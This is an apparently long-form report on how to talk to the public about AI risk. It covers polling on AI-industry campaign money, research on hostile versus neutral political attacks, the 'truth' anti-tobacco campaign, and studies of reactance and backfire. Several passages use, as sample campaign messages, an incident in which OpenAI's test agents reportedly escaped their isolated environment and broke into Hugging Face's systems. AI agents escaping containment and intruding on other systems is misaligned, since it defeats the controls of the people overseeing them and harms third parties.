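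The two messages also differed in their policies and in whether they mentioned China, so the preference doesn't show that blaming billionaires put people off. The groups were also smaller than the full sample, and a group of 300 would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

The different results may come from what the messages promised. Blue Rose's script offered guaranteed jobs and healthcare, while Way to Win's populist message offered regulation. A survey of 6,100 people by the Rural Urban Bridge Initiative and the Center for Working-Class Politics partly supports this explanation. In The Nation's *Why the Democrats’ Path Back to Power Runs Through the Kitchen Table*, the two groups report that people preferred populist messages about the cost of living, which included clear remedies, over warnings about fascism and oligarchy. The most successful message was mainly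 about rent, groceries and pay, and mentioned "the biggest corporations" only briefly.

The researchers also think some messages attacking elites fail because they are condescending. For example, saying that billionaires have tricked working people into blaming each other implies that the listener was fooled. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers wrote several of the winning messages themselves. They asked about voting, and none of the messages they quote mentions AI.

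Way to Win and Lake Research Partners later measured people's voting intentions before and after playing them a set of messages. According to The New Republic's *Bashing Trump Isn’t the Best Way to Win These Fickle Voters*, Democrats went from one point behind to nine points ahead. Populist messages and messages about specific harms from corruption did better than general attacks on Donald Trump. The before-and-after change can't show which message caused the gain, or how much of it would have occurred in a comparison group.

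Many voters find it more convincing to blame politicians than companies. Indivisible (2026), a progressive campaign group, concluded from its August research that politicians who rig the system are "the top villain". At least 80% of voters in each of its samples strongly favoured stopping data centres from passing their infrastructure costs on to other customers, and more than 70% strongly favoured limiting billionaires' influence on elections. Campaigners can blame both politicians and companies by attacking politicians who take money from AI companies.

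### AI money in political campaigns

Much of the industry's political money goes through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams reports that about 85% were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterm elections. About 72% were concerned about money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group. Roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs funded by AI companies or their executives. About three in five Republicans said the same.

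The poll's sponsor, Guardrails Action, has an interest in this result because it campaigns for strong AI regulation. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, used the poll to warn candidates against taking the industry's support. She also speaks for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with Democrats. Thomas told Holzman, in an interview in *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*, about a memo that Guardrails Alliance sent to Democratic members of Congress after the midterms. One narrative it recommended was that "AI oligarchs and their political allies" are out of step with the public.

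The sponsor's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and AI companies are unpopular in other polls too. The larger problem is that people were predicting their own votes. A loyal Democrat whose chance of voting for her party's candidate falls from 98% to 95% can truthfully say that she is "less likely" to support him, but she will almost certainly still vote for him. Respondents also learned about the donation from the question, but most voters wouldn't otherwise know about it.

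In an April 2026 Politico poll (Newsmax, *Poll*, 2026), only 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, the main super PAC backing the AI industry, while 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association. Most ads from AI super PACs in Texas didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An opponent would therefore have to make the super PACs' spending an issue before it could lose a candidate votes, and Senator Chris Murphy has urged Democrats to do so.

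Some AI money also supports regulation, so a general attack on "AI money" applies to funders on both sides of the regulation debate. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several investors fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports public safeguards.

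The two sides opposed each other in a New York primary in June 2026. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and an affiliate of Public First Action supported him. Bores lost, but one race can't show whether voters punish candidates for taking AI money, since many other things affect an election. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that supporters of AI safety rules were "far from silenced" in that week's primaries.

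A survey experiment could test the poll's main claim more directly. It would describe the same candidate to all respondents, add a sentence about money from an AI super PAC for a random half, and then ask everyone whom they would vote for. A third group could read about money from another industry, to show whether AI money reduces support for a candidate more than other corporate money does.

### Testing the effect of a leader's name

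No published experiment appears to have added or removed a leader's name in an otherwise identical message about AI. The closest attempts changed other things too or had no comparison. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the first script used three leaders' warnings but didn't blame the leaders, and the second replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident. Toscano and Stone removed the names from quotations but didn't test a version that kept them. Way to Win's AI message mentioned "tech billionaires", but the message it was compared with proposed a different policy.

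A proper test could show each person one of five versions of a short text about an AI system that caused harm. One version would blame no one, and the others would blame a named chief executive, his company, the AI industry or "tech billionaires". Everyone would answer the same questions about their anger and concern, who was responsible, whether new rules would help and which remedy they preferred. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two versions would take about 1,100 people per version, or 5,500 in total.

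The version of the message that names a company leader should use several executives, with each reader seeing one chosen at random. A test that used only Musk would partly measure what people already think of him.

The Democratic group Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who favoured more regulation, has started a $1.1 million project on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). The group's chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, said that getting this right would be critical to "winning people's votes". Blue Rose's tests did not ask about concern or specific safety measures, and the new project will leave the same gap unless it does.

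## Hostile and neutral criticism compared

A *hostile message* criticizes its target by attacking its motives or character, while a neutral one states the same facts without the attack. Political scientists have studied attacks for decades, mostly in election advertising, and health researchers have evaluated an American campaign that set teenagers against cigarette companies. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on AI, so campaigners who disagree about how harshly to treat AI companies have to reason largely from these studies.

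### Criticism and incivility

Criticism is a negative judgement of what someone did. Incivility is insulting or contemptuous language, and a message can contain one without the other. A campaign group could describe the break-in at Hugging Face in three ways:

- Neutral: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face."
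- Critical: "OpenAI tested its agents without making sure it could contain them, and they broke into another company. It should stop such tests until outsiders have inspected its safeguards."
- Hostile: "The greedy frauds who run OpenAI let their agents loose on another company because they don't care who gets hurt."

The critical version adds a judgement of OpenAI's conduct and a remedy, and readers can check the judgement against what happened. The hostile version adds an insult and a claim about motives, and the incident is evidence for neither. Either can appear without the other. For example, "OpenAI's leaders put profit ahead of other people's safety" attacks their motives without insulting them. An experiment that compared only the neutral and hostile versions couldn't show whether the blame, the claim about motives or the insult caused any difference in readers' responses.

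In *Beyond Negativity*, Brooks and Geer (2007) used an experiment on a large national sample to separate three features of campaign messages: whether they were positive or negative, whether they were civil, and whether they dealt with issues or a candidate's personal traits. They concluded that uncivil attacks seem less worrying for elections than many observers fear.

Readers also disagree about what counts as uncivil. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a study of how people perceive political attacks, participants found an attack more uncivil when it came from a candidate described as aggressive, or when the rest of the campaign was uncivil too. People with populist beliefs or authoritarian tendencies saw less incivility. Whether people punished the candidate depended partly on these perceptions. Readers might therefore punish a campaign group with a reputation for anger more than a professional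 body for the same harsh sentence.

Hostility can affect at least four outcomes:

- opinion of the target, such as OpenAI or its leaders
- opinion of the sender, where a loss of liking or trust is called *backlash*
- concern about the issue, here the danger from AI
- attention, meaning whether people notice the message, remember it and want to know more

Someone who reads a campaign group's hostile criticism of OpenAI might think less of the company, dislike the group and remember the incident it describes for months, yet be no more worried about AI than before.

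### What attacks do to each side in an election

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies. Each finding compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

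| Outcome | Findings | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the advertisement | 21 | +0.35 | 0.11 to 0.59 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Interest in the campaign | 10 | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.05 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
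| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the target would lose about 3.5 points of liking and the attacker about 5. These averages give more weight to larger studies and correct for imprecise survey questions. Without these adjustments, the losses look much bigger (0.29 standard deviations for the target and 0.37 for the attacker) because many of the largest effects come from small studies.

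Lau and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that attacks usually lower opinion of the attacker even more than opinion of the target. The two intervals overlap, and the two averages come partly from different studies. Only ten studies compared the losses directly. Their average favoured the target by 0.13, but the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.40, so either side could lose more. The evidence is stronger that attacks had almost no average effect on votes. According to Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, later work found that attacks hurt their targets only at certain times and among small groups of voters, and that their effect on votes soon faded.

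The meta-analysis also can't separate the effect of incivility from that of criticism in general, because Lau and colleagues accepted each study's own definition of a negative campaign. A polite attack on an opponent's voting record is therefore grouped with a personal insult. They also compared types of study and advertisement, but found no consistent differences in the effects on opinions of either candidate.

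Success also means something different in an election than in a campaign about AI. A candidate gains nothing if an attack makes voters dislike both sides equally. A campaign group isn't running against OpenAI, so it might accept some dislike if its attacks led people to support safety tests. The meta-analysis doesn't cover concern or policy support, so it can't show whether attacks would have that effect.

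In its results, negative campaigns also slightly reduced trust in government (−0.07) and people's belief that they can influence politics (−0.04). These are losses of only 1 or 2 points on the same 100-point scale, but they matter for policy because AI campaigners ask people to believe that governments can control the companies and that calling a representative is worthwhile. In Witte's terms, repeated attacks could weaken the sense of efficacy that turns fear into action.

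### What insults add

The best evidence on incivility itself comes from *The Montagu Principle* (2018), by the psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka. They ran four experiments with 4,837 people, using real exchanges between Donald Trump and his adversaries and a speech by an invented politician. They named the principle after Montagu's saying that "civility costs nothing and buys everything".

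Uncivil remarks lowered the speaker's reputation but had little effect on the reputation of the person attacked or the speaker's party, or on who seemed to have won the exchange. Even people who called themselves diehard Trump supporters rated him more favourably when he answered a personal attack civilly. Incivility damaged the speaker's reputation by making him seem less warm, and had less effect on how honest he seemed.

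This last result suggests that people may dislike a rude campaign group and still believe its facts, if insults make a speaker seem less warm more than they make the speaker seem less honest. Few people need to like a safety organisation to accept that an AI system broke into a company. But the experiments were about politicians, whose supporters and opponents already had firm views. People who have never heard of a group may use its tone to judge whether it is reliable.

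The political scientists Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney reached a more favourable conclusion about harshness. They argued that researchers should consider an attack's *relevance* (whether it concerns something that matters to voters) as well as its civility. In their survey experiment with nearly 700 people, *The dimensions of negative messages* (2008), both affected how people judged the target. For *Variability in Citizens' Reactions to Different Types of Negative Campaigns* (2011), they combined a survey on 21 Senate races with data on each race's advertisements and news coverage. They found that uncivil attacks on relevant subjects had the strongest effect, especially on people who dislike negative politics.

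*Variability in citizens' reactions to different types of negative campaigns*, the Journalist's Resource's summary of the Senate study, reports that more than 1,000 voters took part. Fridkin and Kenney classed 47% of the negative advertisements as uncivil and 88% as relevant. Voters thought less of sitting senators who used attacks that were both uncivil and irrelevant, while challengers who did the same suffered less for it. Fridkin later warned, in ASU Now's *ASU professors 'take aim' at attack advertising* (2019), that such attacks may also discourage people who dislike negativity from participating.

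The two pairs of researchers seem to disagree over whether an insult hurts its target, perhaps partly because they studied different targets. Nearly everyone already had an opinion of Trump and his best-known adversaries, so they learned little from another insult. Many voters know less about a Senate candidate, so they can learn from an advertisement about his record, whatever its tone. The Senate study was also a survey. Candidates choose where and when to attack, and they may use their harshest advertisements against opponents who already have a weakness. Frimer and Skitka's experiments don't have that problem.

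This suggests that, for AI, what a message criticizes may matter more than how harshly it is worded. The critical message about Hugging Face is relevant because it concerns how a company handles dangerous systems. A joke about an executive's haircut or his bunker would be both uncivil and irrelevant, the combination that hurt sitting senators.

### Attacks and attention

Attacks are easier to remember, but they may not make people want to hear more from the attacker. PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire* (2023) describes research by Matthew Feinberg and Frimer in which incivility reduced interest in what politicians had to say. The researchers did not know whether interest in the politician's party also fell. An uncivil politician might make civil colleagues look better by comparison.

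Attacks can also draw attention to their target. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* reports two studies of advertisements against President Obama's health insurance law. In the first, states where opponents spent more attacking the law in 2014 had higher enrolment in its insurance. This is weak evidence on its own, because the states differed in many other ways. The second was a randomised experiment with 300 people, which also covered a set of school standards. Attack advertisements led people to look for more information and so to learn more, and people who knew more tended to be more supportive.

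An attack on an AI product could similarly work as free publicity, because someone who reads that a chatbot is dangerously persuasive may try it. This is backfire on the issue itself, where opinion moves in the opposite direction to the message. Whether it happens probably depends on what people find when they look. The insurance law offered a benefit that many had not known about, while a search for the Hugging Face incident would mostly turn up more about the break-in.

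### How little advertisements differ

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 real campaign advertisements in 59 experiments, run under the same conditions over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. They randomly assigned 34,000 people in total to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked people how favourably they viewed the candidate in the advertisement and how they would vote.

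On average, an advertisement changed opinion of its subject by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack and promotional advertisements had about the same effect, which varied little with who paid for them or which party the viewer supported. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight errors in the published figures, but the corrections did not change these averages or the conclusions.

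Attacks and promotion worked about equally well, but the estimates are imprecise. The estimated difference between them was −0.017 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. For voting intention, attacks did 2.8 percentage points better, with an interval from about −0.3 to 5.9. Both intervals are wide compared with the average effect of an advertisement, so although neither type had a large effect, one could still work twice as well as the other. The experiments measured opinion of the candidate the advertisement was about, so they can't show how much attacking hurt opinion of the attacker.

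Coppock and colleagues' warning about selective publication applies to research on tone in general. A few of their 59 results looked large, including a gain of 0.43 points and a loss of almost half a point. If journals had published only those, researchers might have invented explanations for why these advertisements worked or failed, although chance could account for the differences. For the same reason, Fridkin and Kenney's finding that relevance, civility and the voter's tolerance all interact needs repeating. But Coppock and colleagues didn't sort their advertisements by civility or relevance, so they haven't refuted it.

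These small effects may not carry over to AI. By 2016, most Americans had known of Trump and Hillary Clinton for decades. Opinions of AI seem easier to change, since the long article on its risks changed readers' views much more than these advertisements changed viewers'. A hostile or neutral message about a little-known AI company could therefore have more effect than one about a presidential candidate.

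### The "truth" campaign against cigarette companies

The closest long-running parallel to attacks on AI companies is the American anti-smoking campaign "truth". It began in 2000 with money from a 1998 settlement between 46 states and the country's five largest cigarette makers, according to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the campaign for 12- to 17-year-olds. In the advertisements, risk-taking young people presented facts about the industry, such as how it marketed cigarettes and obscured their health effects.

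*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared "truth" with "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign the cigarette maker Philip Morris was running at the same time. The study surveyed 12-to-17-year-olds by telephone before "truth" began and again ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements consistently held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes and beliefs, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not.

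Philip Morris withdrew its anti-smoking television advertisements in September 2002. In *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step*, Myers (2002) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and cited an American Legacy Foundation study suggesting that the advertisements might make teenagers more open to smoking. The foundation ran a rival campaign, but later researchers also found the Philip Morris advertisements weak.

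"Truth" beat a campaign whose sponsor sold cigarettes, so the result doesn't show that attacking an industry works better than a neutral message, though it is often taken as proof of this. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, a 2025 study, reports that internal documents show companies designed such campaigns mainly as public relations. The advertisements avoided the health effects of smoking, and their "just say no" tone may have annoyed teenagers. A better test would compare "Truth" with an advertisement from the same foundation that gave the health facts without mentioning the companies.

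Teenagers who already disliked smoking may also have paid more attention to anti-smoking advertisements and remembered them better. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing places instead of relying on what teenagers remembered. The evidence summary *truth campaign* describes how Farrelly and colleagues compared media markets (areas that receive the same television stations) where the campaign ran more advertising with those where it ran less. If "truth" worked, smoking should have fallen more in the markets with more advertising. The method still depends on the markets being similar in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals, markets and states.

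One of these studies followed young people from 1997 to 2004. It estimated that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004, according to the review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*. The analysis of the later FinishIt campaign gives the figure as "more than 450,000", which presents an upper figure as a minimum. It also reports that smoking among 12-to-17-year-olds fell from 23% when "truth" began to 9% in 2013. "Truth" can't be credited with the whole fall, because it ran alongside other measures such as smoke-free laws.

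Some evidence suggests that such campaigns worked partly through people's opinion of the industry. The same review describes a study of young adults in states with and without aggressive anti-industry campaigns. The odds of believing that cigarette companies lie were 1.6 times as high in the campaign states. If 60% believed this elsewhere, that would mean about 71% did in the campaign states. People with worse opinions of the companies also tended to be less far along the path to regular smoking. But *The Effect of Branding to Promote Healthy Behavior* lists dislike of the industry as only one of five themes that researchers use to measure the attitudes "truth" promoted, along with others such as independence and disapproval of social smoking. Nobody has separated the effect of attacking the industry from the effects of the campaign's other themes.

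### The lawsuit over "vilification"

The settlement that paid for "truth" barred the foundation from using the education fund for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. In 2001 the foundation broadcast a radio advertisement in which a dog walker called the cigarette maker Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Lorillard accused the foundation of breaking the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. American Legacy Foundation* (2006) that the advertisements were neither personal attacks nor vilification.

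The judges decided that a campaign could mock a company and expose its conduct without vilifying it, which is much the same distinction as the one between the critical and hostile messages about OpenAI. The foundation had a strong legal reason to base its "truth" advertisements on facts and avoid plain insults, so their success is evidence for sharp, sometimes mocking criticism, but gives little support to a campaign that calls AI executives frauds or murderers.

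### How AI differs from tobacco

A teenager who believed the "truth" advertisements could protect herself by not smoking, but people can't protect themselves from AI risk by refusing a single product. AI campaigners mostly want new laws, so they need public support for those laws, while the evaluations of "truth" measured attitudes to tobacco and whether young people smoked.

AI also has many satisfied users, whereas about three-quarters of the audience for "truth" didn't smoke when the campaign began, so it mainly asked them to carry on as they were. A third of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and many others use it for work or study. A message that condemns the whole industry may seem to accuse these people too, or may not match their experience.

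The charge that the "truth" campaign made against cigarette companies doesn't fully apply to AI companies either. Its advertisements revealed a danger that cigarette companies had tried to obscure, whereas the heads of AI companies have told the public that their products might end humanity. Campaigners could instead expose other things, such as accidents during tests or the money that AI companies spend against candidates who favour regulation. These facts might work in a similar way, by showing people that a company behaves differently from how it presents itself, but this is a guess based on the tobacco industry, and no one has tested it.

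### The argument over enmity

People who work to reduce AI risk disagree about hostility for reasons beyond its effect on public opinion. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started a long argument by claiming that some activists are making a catastrophe more likely. The post distinguishes conflict, in which the parties can still look for an arrangement that suits both, from enmity, in which they generally stop looking. Telling people that two groups hate each other can help make it true, and groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try.

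The post's main example is a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The post's author doubts that this is true and objects that hardly anyone asked whether it was helpful to say. One commenter feared that, if the message had any effect, it would lead governments to limit the companies' own safety measures in the name of sovereignty.

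The case against hostility is strongest for people who work at the companies. They make many of the important decisions, and some share the activists' fears. An engineer whom activists call a murderer may decide he has nothing to learn from them. His colleagues may stop trying to persuade him because they now think he can't be persuaded. One commenter worried that people who come to think of themselves as evil could feel free to do other harmful things.

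Most people can't judge technical claims about superintelligence, so they look to experts, many of whom work or have worked for AI companies. Some advocates fear that a moral fight with the companies would lose the movement these experts' support. If the argument becomes one between activists and scientists, the activists may lose.

Supporters of hostile criticism claim that the companies already behave as adversaries, and that a group that keeps offering friendship to an enemy is easier to defeat. They could point to the millions of dollars that an affiliate of the industry's super PAC spent to defeat Alex Bores. In their view, responding with hostility gives the companies a reason to negotiate because it makes their present course less attractive. It also gets people to act, which calm disagreement often fails to do.

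Their other main argument is that someone who believes a company may kill everyone, but talks about it as a valued partner, gives the public a false idea of the danger. Listeners may reasonably conclude that a speaker who was really afraid would not be so polite. One commenter adds that softening the truth for the sake of harmony can mislead policymakers. If officials are counting on the heads of rival AI companies to work together, and those heads can't stand each other, it is better to say so.

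Hostile criticism may discredit the AI company leaders whose warnings activists cite, depending on the accusation. Calling a leader a liar undermines his warnings, but calling him reckless does not. A campaign that quotes Altman on extinction and also calls him a fraud therefore weakens its own evidence. Even accusations that leave the warnings credible could lead insiders to stop speaking to activists. But insiders can also be the harshest critics, like the departing Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

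Research on political attacks doesn't test the plausible claim that polite language hides the danger of AI. Those studies compare opinions of candidates, and voters learn little from a candidate's insult about how dangerous anything is. But Johanna's fear article raised perceived risk without attacking anyone, so a writer can convey alarm and still be civil to the companies.

Several people in the debate propose condemning what the companies do without judging the people who run them. This is roughly the critical version of the Hugging Face message. It fits the research better than either extreme, because Frimer and Skitka found that insults hurt the speaker, and the "truth" campaign did well with factual attacks. It won't satisfy those who object to any enmity, because, as one commenter points out, a detailed account of a company's negligence can make people hate it without insults or any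 claim of malice.

### Testing hostile and neutral AI messages directly

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hostile and neutral versions of the same AI warning. Engagious' dial tests and Blue Rose's advertisements come closest, but their scripts differed in much more than tone.

The attack research gives some idea of how large such an experiment would have to be. The rule for the number of people per group is n = 16/d², where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. Detecting backlash as large as the average loss for attackers in the meta-analysis (0.21) would take about 360 people per group. Detecting a difference as large as the average loss for targets (0.14) would take about 820. The effect on concern may be much smaller, since every version would contain the same facts about AI. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 6,400 people per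 group.

The researchers could reasonably start with the three messages about Hugging Face and a civil message that attacks OpenAI's motives. Each message would need a named sender, because people can't lose trust in a group they haven't heard of. The researchers could measure attention by offering participants another message from the same sender and recording who chooses to read it.

Hostile criticism will probably lower an AI company's reputation only a little, because about three-quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the sender is an unfamiliar campaign group, it probably starts near the middle of the trust scale and has further to fall. An experiment comparing hostile and neutral criticism could therefore find that hostility hurts the sender's reputation and barely affects the company's, even if it would do real damage to a company that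 people liked.

An experiment on the general public also can't show whether hostile criticism makes the people who build AI less receptive. That would take a second experiment, in which engineers and researchers in the industry read one of the messages and then say whether they would sign an open letter about AI risk or talk to the group that sent the message.

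## When audiences resist: reactance and backfire

A forceful message can turn people against its sender, or backfire by pushing their views on the issue away from the position it argues for, as some attack advertisements do. It can also cause *reactance*, in which people become angry and argue against the message because they feel it threatens their freedom to choose.

Reactance, backlash and backfire can each happen without the others. A reader who is ordered to cancel her ChatGPT subscription may feel irritated (reactance) and think less of the group that issued the order (backlash), yet still think she should cancel. The order has backfired only if she ends up liking ChatGPT more than she would have without the order.

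### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. He assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they often want to win back a freedom that something threatens or removes, according to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter on the theory. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a 2025 study of pictures in environmental campaigns, describes the theory as four steps, each of which causes the next:

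1. Freedom: a person believes she can choose, for example which chatbot to use.
2. Threat: something makes the choice harder. An attempt to persuade her can be enough, because it puts social pressure on her.
3. Reactance: she feels driven to get the freedom back.
4. Restoration: she does what the message told her not to do, argues against it, runs down whoever sent it, or starts to find the forbidden option more attractive.

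*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, a study of physical and psychological responses, explains that reactance depends partly on how severe the restriction seems and what it means for the person's future. People can also feel reactance over a freedom they don't especially want. For example, someone who rarely opens a chatbot may still resent being ordered never to use one.

Brehm's drive to restore freedom is hard to observe directly. In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed that it consists of anger and negative thoughts, so intertwined that they affect persuasion together. Rival models treated reactance as only an emotion or only a way of thinking. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies compared the models and supported the intertwined one.

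Researchers usually measure reactance with short statements that people rate after reading or watching a message. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical set. Four statements measured the threat to freedom, including "The message tried to make a decision for me". Four more measured whether the message made people feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry. The last three measured whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and thought items.

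The reactance score can also be high for other reasons. Someone who thinks a message is wrong will also have unfavourable thoughts about it, and experiments have found that insults and poor arguments produce the same mix of anger and negative thoughts. An admirer of Sam Altman who reads an attack on him could therefore score high on reactance without feeling that anyone had threatened his freedom. The separate questions about threat help distinguish such cases from reactance.

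### Commands and reminders of choice

The best-tested cause of reactance is commanding language. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and found that language more threatening to people's freedom increased reactance, with a correlation of r = 0.20. A correlation between two groups of equal size converts to a difference in standard deviations by this formula:

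d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

An effect of r = 0.20 is equivalent to d = 0.41, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The effect was slightly larger on anger (r = 0.21) than on negative thoughts (r = 0.17).

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 experiments on the wording of health messages, with 10,658 participants. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the forceful versions used "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice, while the mild versions used words such as "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Most of the experiments changed several features at once, so the effect of removing a single "must" is unknown.

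Giving people a choice of what to do seems to reduce reactance. In an online experiment with 814 people, reported in *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), it did so most when the message was otherwise threatening. Messages about what people could lose caused more reactance in the experiment than messages about what they could gain. The later meta-analysis, which draws on more studies, did not find that difference (r = −0.02), so campaigners have little reason to avoid describing losses for fear of reactance.

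Some messages end with a postscript that reminds readers the decision is theirs. Zhang (2020), in *Effects of Freedom Restoration, Language Variety, and Issue Type on Psychological Reactance*, tested such postscripts with 402 people at a Hong Kong university. The postscripts made a message about organ donation feel less threatening, but Zhang reports no such benefit for messages about binge drinking or political consumerism (buying or boycotting products for political reasons). Formal language made the political consumerism message feel more threatening than colloquial language did.

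That result is discouraging for boycotts of AI products, but it is weak evidence. If each participant read about one issue, the test of the postscript on each issue compared two groups of about 67 people. A test that size can reliably detect only differences of at least 4σ/√67, or about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller but still useful reduction.

Jokes are a less dependable way to reduce reactance. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), an experiment on vaccination messages, reported that humour lowered reactance to the extent that people found it funny, but raised reactance in other ways.

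### Why angry readers can still change their minds

A message can annoy people with its tone and still give them good reasons. Its total effect is the sum of two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on reactance × effect of reactance on persuasion)

The correlations in *Message effects on psychological reactance* give a rough size for the second part. Persuasion correlated at −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. Forceful language therefore changes persuasion by about 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.048 through anger and 0.17 × −0.18 = −0.031 through negative thoughts. The effect through anger alone lowers persuasion by about 0.10 standard deviations. Adding the effect through negative thoughts makes the drop 0.16, which is probably too high because the two effects overlap. On the same 100-point scale, the drop is about 2 to 4 points.

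The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis gained about 7 points, so a frightening message in commanding language might still gain 3 to 5. The loss from commanding language could be smaller, because the correlations don't prove that anger prevents persuasion. People who disagreed with a message from the start would be both angrier and harder to persuade.

Giving orders is more likely to backfire when a message has a weak direct effect. If a mild version would raise support for a law by only 2 points, and giving orders lowers support by 4, the commanding version would leave support 2 points lower than no message at all. This is a calculation from averages, not an experimental result.

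Petrova warns that repeated orders could build general resistance to health advice and end in a "boomerang effect". She also describes the link between reactance and persuasion as relatively weak. A message can be less persuasive without moving people in the wrong direction, and the meta-analysis doesn't establish that such movement occurs.

### How often messages backfire

The modern idea of a "backfire effect" comes largely from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In the study, conservatives who read that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Many journalists took this to mean that showing stubborn people facts that contradict their beliefs strengthens those beliefs.

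Later experiments found little sign of backfire. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 politically divisive issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, report that an earlier count of 36 issues found one case. Chance alone would produce about that many, since at a 5% significance level 2.5% of tests would show a false effect in the wrong direction, and 36 × 0.025 is 0.9.

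Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to see whether arguments push opponents further away from the position being argued for. "Backlash", the term in their title, means the same as *backfire* here. They measured people's views before the experiments and analysed supporters and opponents separately, because an overall average could hide a group whose views moved in the opposite direction to the argument.

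- Gun control: 2,122 Americans took part shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence against gun laws lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Evidence for gun laws had almost no effect on opponents.
- The minimum wage: 1,169 people watched two videos. Opponents who saw two videos in favour of an increase supported one by 0.77 points more, on a seven-point scale, than opponents who saw one video from each side.
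- The death penalty: 686 people read two research summaries. Replacing two summaries that said it increases crime with two that said it reduces crime raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, again on a seven-point scale.

Of 24 estimates across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the message. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to fall either way, the chance of at least 23 falling in the message's direction would be 25/2²⁴, about 1.5 in a million. The true chance is higher because many of the estimates come from the same people, but luck is still a poor explanation. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight mistakes in the published article, none of which affects the conclusion.

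These results don't rule out that some people shifted against the message. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have answered both with and without a message, so a few individual reversals could go undetected in a group's average.

Apparent reversals can also come from poor measurement. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found a strong link between how much a corrected claim seemed to backfire and how unreliable its survey item was. If someone answering an unclear question happens to rate their belief in a claim at 4 before a correction and 6 after it, the correction seems to have backfired even if it had no effect.

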